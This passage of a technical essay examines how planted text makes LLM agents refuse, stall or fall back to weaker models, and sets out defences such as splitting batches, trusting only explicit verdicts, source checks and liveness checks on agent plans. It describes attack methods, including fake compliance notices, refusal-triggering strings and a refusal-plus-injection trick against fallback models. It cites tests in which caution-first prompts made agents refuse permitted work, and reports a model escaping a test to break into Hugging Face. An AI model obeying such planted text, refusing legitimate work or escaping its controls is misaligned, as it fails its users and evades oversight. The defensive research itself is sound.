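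Processing each document in a separate call costs more because the program has to repeat its instructions each time. If the instructions take up 2,000 tokens and each document takes up 1,000, the model reads 3 million tokens to process 1,000 documents with one per call, and 1.1 million with 20 per call.

A program can avoid most of these extra calls by splitting only the batches that the model refuses. It sends 20 documents at a time and, after a refusal, tries each half separately and keeps dividing whichever half fails. Finding one tainted document among 20 this way takes eight to ten extra calls. The whole job then needs about 100 calls instead of 1,000, and the agent still loses only five documents. This assumes that a single document causes each refusal, but a classifier might react to several borderline passages together.

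Isolation works less well when the agent has to read several documents together. The clerk's agent can extract the delivery terms from each supplier's page separately and compare them afterwards. A malware scanner may have more trouble, because one file in a package can contain scrambled code and another the key to unscramble it, and each may look harmless on its own.

### Treating outside text as evidence

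Separate calls limit the damage from text that stops a model, and better instructions can make some of that text less likely to work. SentinelLABS advises developers of malware triage tools to treat the contents of a sample as hostile input, never as instructions, and to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model entirely. A model following this approach would treat a fake error message like those in macOS.Gaslight, such as a report of a full disk, as part of the file.

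*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* reports a test of this approach against false warnings. The researcher added a false compliance-hold notice to documents, forbidding the agent to publish, send or submit anything. The notice stopped Gemini 3 Flash from doing work it could otherwise complete in 9.8% of 51 tasks. This figure rose to 86.3% when the agent was instructed to put caution first. The same instruction raised it from 22% to 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 27% to 41% for GPT-5.4.

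The researcher then labelled each source by how much the agent should trust it, and instructed the agent to check any unverified warning against official records or the document itself before stopping because of it. The table shows how often the agents completed 15 document tasks despite the false warning.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Caution first | Check the source first |
|---|---|---|---|
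| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

Instructions to check the source mostly undid the harm that the cautious instructions had done to GPT-5.4 and Gemini, since both models had done about as well with ordinary instructions. In a second set of tasks, about publishing documents, GPT-5.4 completed 38% with the instructions to check the source and 50% with the ordinary ones. The planted notice also contained a statement that it was unverified and came from a low-trust source, which a real attacker would be unlikely to include.

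When the researcher forged the trust label, the agents refused only between 0% and 20% of the document tasks, because they could still compare the warning with the official record. The method therefore needs a reliable record to check, and many web pages have none.

Telling agents to doubt warnings might also lead them to ignore real ones. In seven document tasks with confidential material, DeepSeek leaked it once under the new instructions and never under the ordinary ones. In the publishing tasks, two models leaked less under the new instructions and the third leaked more. These samples are too small to settle the question, so a company should test for leaks before it relies on such instructions. The instructions have no effect on a separate classifier.

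### Recording a refusal and removing its cause

A program needs to record refusals separately. In the invoice example, each call returns yes or no, but a refused call returns neither. If the program treats a missing answer as no, an invoice disappears from the accounts without an error. A third value, such as "not read", would prevent this. It would also have helped the clerk who found 199 comparisons in the morning instead of 200.

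Anthropic tells developers to use the stop reason to detect a refusal, since the refusal's category may be missing, and to discard any partial output. Otherwise, a malware report that breaks off after describing the harmless parts could look complete.

The program then has to remove the text that caused the refusal. If the model accepted the previous request, the likely cause is something the program has added since. A program that saves its state after each accepted request can return to that point and leave out the text added since. This would probably have spared Tom's operator most of the search through five services.

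Deleting the empty reply is not enough. According to OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, the program now leaves empty failed replies out of what the model sees but keeps them in the stored record. It still shows the model tool calls that finished before the failure, one of which may have fetched the tainted page.

It also helps to replace the page with a short note that a safety filter blocked it, so that the model can look for another source or tell the clerk what is missing. Otherwise, the model may fetch the same page again because it still lacks the second supplier's terms.

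Retrying can do harm if the agent has already acted. An agent that sent an order and then met a refusal might send it again when it retries. When the result of a tool call is missing, OpenClaw tells the model that the outcome is unknown. The model should check whether the action took place before retrying it, unless the action is safe to repeat.

### Limits on time and tokens

Some planted text slows an agent down without making it refuse. *OTora* (2026) describes attacks that made agents take more than ten times as long while their answers stayed correct. A company that checked only the answers would miss these attacks. Limits on time, tokens and tool calls would contain them, as well as the time-consuming tasks that Greshake and colleagues gave Bing Chat.

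Each document needs its own limit, because a single document could use up a limit on the whole run. The agent can then abandon a document that reaches its limit and continue with the next. A legitimate but very long contract may also reach its limit, so the program should record it as unread and perhaps retry it later with a higher one.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) includes rate limits and circuit breakers, two older safeguards, among its design patterns for agents. A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing, which saves tokens when a model provider has an outage. But if the breaker counts refusals as failures, an attacker could send several tainted documents in a row and cut the agent off from its model. The breaker should therefore count only errors from the service itself.

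### After a refusal

The rule that would have helped most against Hades is Zscaler's advice to "treat absence of verdict as a signal, not a pass". After the model replies, the program can enforce this by releasing a file only if the verdict is explicitly clean and sending every other file to a further check. It must also confirm that the model received the whole file, or the file with the phrase repeated over and over could still get through.

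The next check should be one that planted text can't easily stop. Fixed rules take few resources to run. A second model can catch things that rules miss, but the same text may stop it too. A person can understand what the text is for, but takes longer and may become careless.

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, and they looked less carefully the more requests they saw. Analysts who receive hundreds of refused files, nearly all harmless, might also become less careful. A company could reduce this risk by using the rules to sort the files first and grouping those that contain the same planted text.

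Some tasks don't need a person to take over after a refusal. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette suggests that a program could serve a stored answer or apply a fixed rule instead. For the clerk, last week's delivery terms, clearly dated, might be enough until someone can look at the page. A malware scanner can safely reuse an old verdict only if the file has not changed.

Frichette also recommends alerting when refusals rise and isolating sessions with repeated refusals. Small attacks may be hard to notice this way. If a classifier wrongly refuses one in 200 ordinary documents, a clean batch of 1,000 will produce about five refusals. Five tainted documents would raise the total to about ten, but chance alone would produce ten or more in about 3% of clean batches. Counting refusals by sender, website or software package would help, because ten from one sender would be much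 more suspicious than ten from different senders.

### Refusal rates and fallback models

In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty* argued that security teams should measure how often their models refuse legitimate work and have an alternative ready. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, which refused. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run itself, and the switch delayed its response.

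Hugging Face had the staff and equipment to switch quickly, which most companies lack. Talos describes several ways to prepare. A company can run its own model, which requires scarce hardware and specialists, or rent computers to run a model of its choice. It can also keep its usual cloud model and automatically send refused requests to a less restricted one. Talos's most speculative suggestion is that companies in the same industry share and jointly govern a model, though they might all need it during the same attack.

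Measuring how often a model refuses ordinary work is useful and takes little effort, but the average rate doesn't show how a system behaves under attack. A model that refuses 1% of normal files might refuse every file that contains a certain paragraph. A company should therefore also test files with planted text and check how its program handles the model's response.

The fallback model should be tested in the same way. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* evaluates 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work. Higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked answers, so a more expensive setting does not guarantee fewer refusals.

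A fallback model can also make an agent less safe. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that smaller and cheaper models are easier to manipulate, and advises against using older or weaker ones for agents that have tools or read untrusted messages. An attacker could put two texts in one file: a passage about weapons that makes the main model refuse, and an injection that works on the weaker fallback model. After the refusal, the agent would pass the file to the fallback model, which the attacker could then control.

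The danger depends on what the fallback can do. A malware scanner could give the fallback one file at a time, with no tools or memory, and accept only a few fixed answers. The scanner can block any file the fallback calls malicious, while files it calls clean still have to pass the other checks. An attacker who fools the fallback then gains little, though analysts have more files to read.

An unrestricted fallback is harder to justify in a public assistant than in a malware scanner, because a user who wanted help with a weapon could reach the fallback just by making the first model refuse. The company running a malware scanner writes the requests and decides who sees the answers, so it can take more responsibility for what the model produces. This is the stronger part of Talos's case for letting security teams set their own limits, but it doesn't extend to every product that sometimes refuses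 a harmless request.

### What providers offer developers

Anthropic now offers automatic fallback for most of its newer models. If a classifier refuses a request, the API can send the same request to another Claude model within the same call. Developers can name up to three alternatives or let Anthropic choose based on the refusal category. The response shows which model answered. On other platforms, or with Claude Haiku 5.5, developers can use Anthropic's client software for a similar fallback.

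These fallbacks are restricted. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, a request that Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 refuses may go to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The restriction reduces the danger of misuse, but the planted text may also stop the second model. In Tracebit's tests, for example, text about biology stopped Opus 4.8.

After a fallback, later requests in the conversation go straight to the second model for about an hour, if the developer leaves fallback on. This avoids paying for a refusal each time, because the page with the planted text is still in the history. But planted text can therefore move a whole conversation to an older model. The developer can avoid this by removing the page from the history.

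An attacker could also try to overload the fallback model. If that model has reached its rate limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal, so developers need enough capacity for a sudden rise in refusals. They should also limit retries separately for each request, since an agent that uses sub-agents can produce several refusals in one turn. Each sub-agent's calls need their own fallback setting.

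Refusals can waste money as well as time. Anthropic charges for a refusal in its biological category even if the model has written nothing, because it measures few false positives in that category. A planted passage about a biological weapon could therefore make the victim pay for each failed attempt. Refusals in the cyber category are free if they come before any output.

Automatic fallback does not work for batch jobs, such as the clerk's 200 overnight comparisons. The developer has to collect the refused items and resubmit them to another model. *Fallbacks*, the documentation for a testing program from the UK's AI Security Institute, says the program's fallback option works only with Anthropic's own API. On the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the program ignores the option and displays a warning. The program reports refusals under their own stop reason, so a tester can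 separate them from wrong answers.

The category and explanation that now come with a refusal also appear on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. When Anthropic released Fable 5, some of its safeguards were invisible to users, and a program can't record or count refusals that it can't detect. In a June 2026 statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company called this the wrong trade-off, apologised, and promised that the API would give a reason for every flagged request.

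Anthropic also recommends that developers record every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and set an alert on the difference between the two counts, which is the number of requests that neither model answered. An attack that only moves conversations to an older fallback model doesn't change this difference, so developers should also monitor the number of fallbacks.

### Why stopping injected commands is not enough

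Several designs from 2025 give strong protection against injected commands, but they don't guarantee that the agent finishes its task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues name denial of service among attackers' aims. But the principle behind their six patterns is only that untrusted text, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings, so an agent that does nothing satisfies it.

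In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model chooses its actions before it reads any outside text. Suppose a user asks the agent to email today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar, have a model format the entries, and send the email. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient. But if the entry makes the formatting model refuse, the program may still run every step and send the boss an apology or an empty message instead of the schedule.

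A fixed plan can also make an agent less able to recover. An ordinary agent that can't read one supplier's page might look for the terms elsewhere. An agent whose plan can't change in response to what it reads can do this only if the plan already includes an alternative. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback for a database agent, which can no longer check whether its results answer the question.

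In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, one model writes a short program from the user's request and never reads outside text. A second model reads that text but has no tools, and returns only the information the program specifies. CaMeL records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks these records before every tool call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all injections in AgentDojo with comparable task performance.

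CaMeL's rules allow or deny one tool call at a time. They can prevent a payment to an account number taken from a stranger's email, but they can't easily require that a payment takes place. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain this using the distinction between safety properties (something bad never happens) and liveness properties (something good eventually happens). CaMeL checks only the calls that the program makes, so it can't detect that one is missing.

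CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. It turns the plan into a diagram of possible steps and tests rules such as this one, for a security team that has to isolate an infected computer:

**AF**(isolate_host)

**A** means on every possible path and **F** means eventually, so the rule requires every path through the plan to eventually isolate the computer. If a path doesn't, CaMeLoT shows the planning model where the plan fails and prompts it for a new one.

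Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for such a team, including one that never isolated the computer and one that opened a ticket but never resolved it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows a gap in CaMeL's design but not how often that gap matters in practice.

They also ran both systems on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL completed only 49. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed a plan that did not do what the user had asked. A stronger planning model might reduce that number. Both systems blocked another 17 tasks.

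CaMeLoT does not close the gap completely either, because it checks the plan before the agent reads anything. Its diagram leads from each step to the next and appears to have no path for a model call that ends in a refusal. A plan could satisfy the rule above and still stop halfway if the second model refuses to read an alert containing weapons text. The security team would need to handle that case in the program, for example by sending any alert the model refuses to a person on duty, who can decide whether to isolate the computer.
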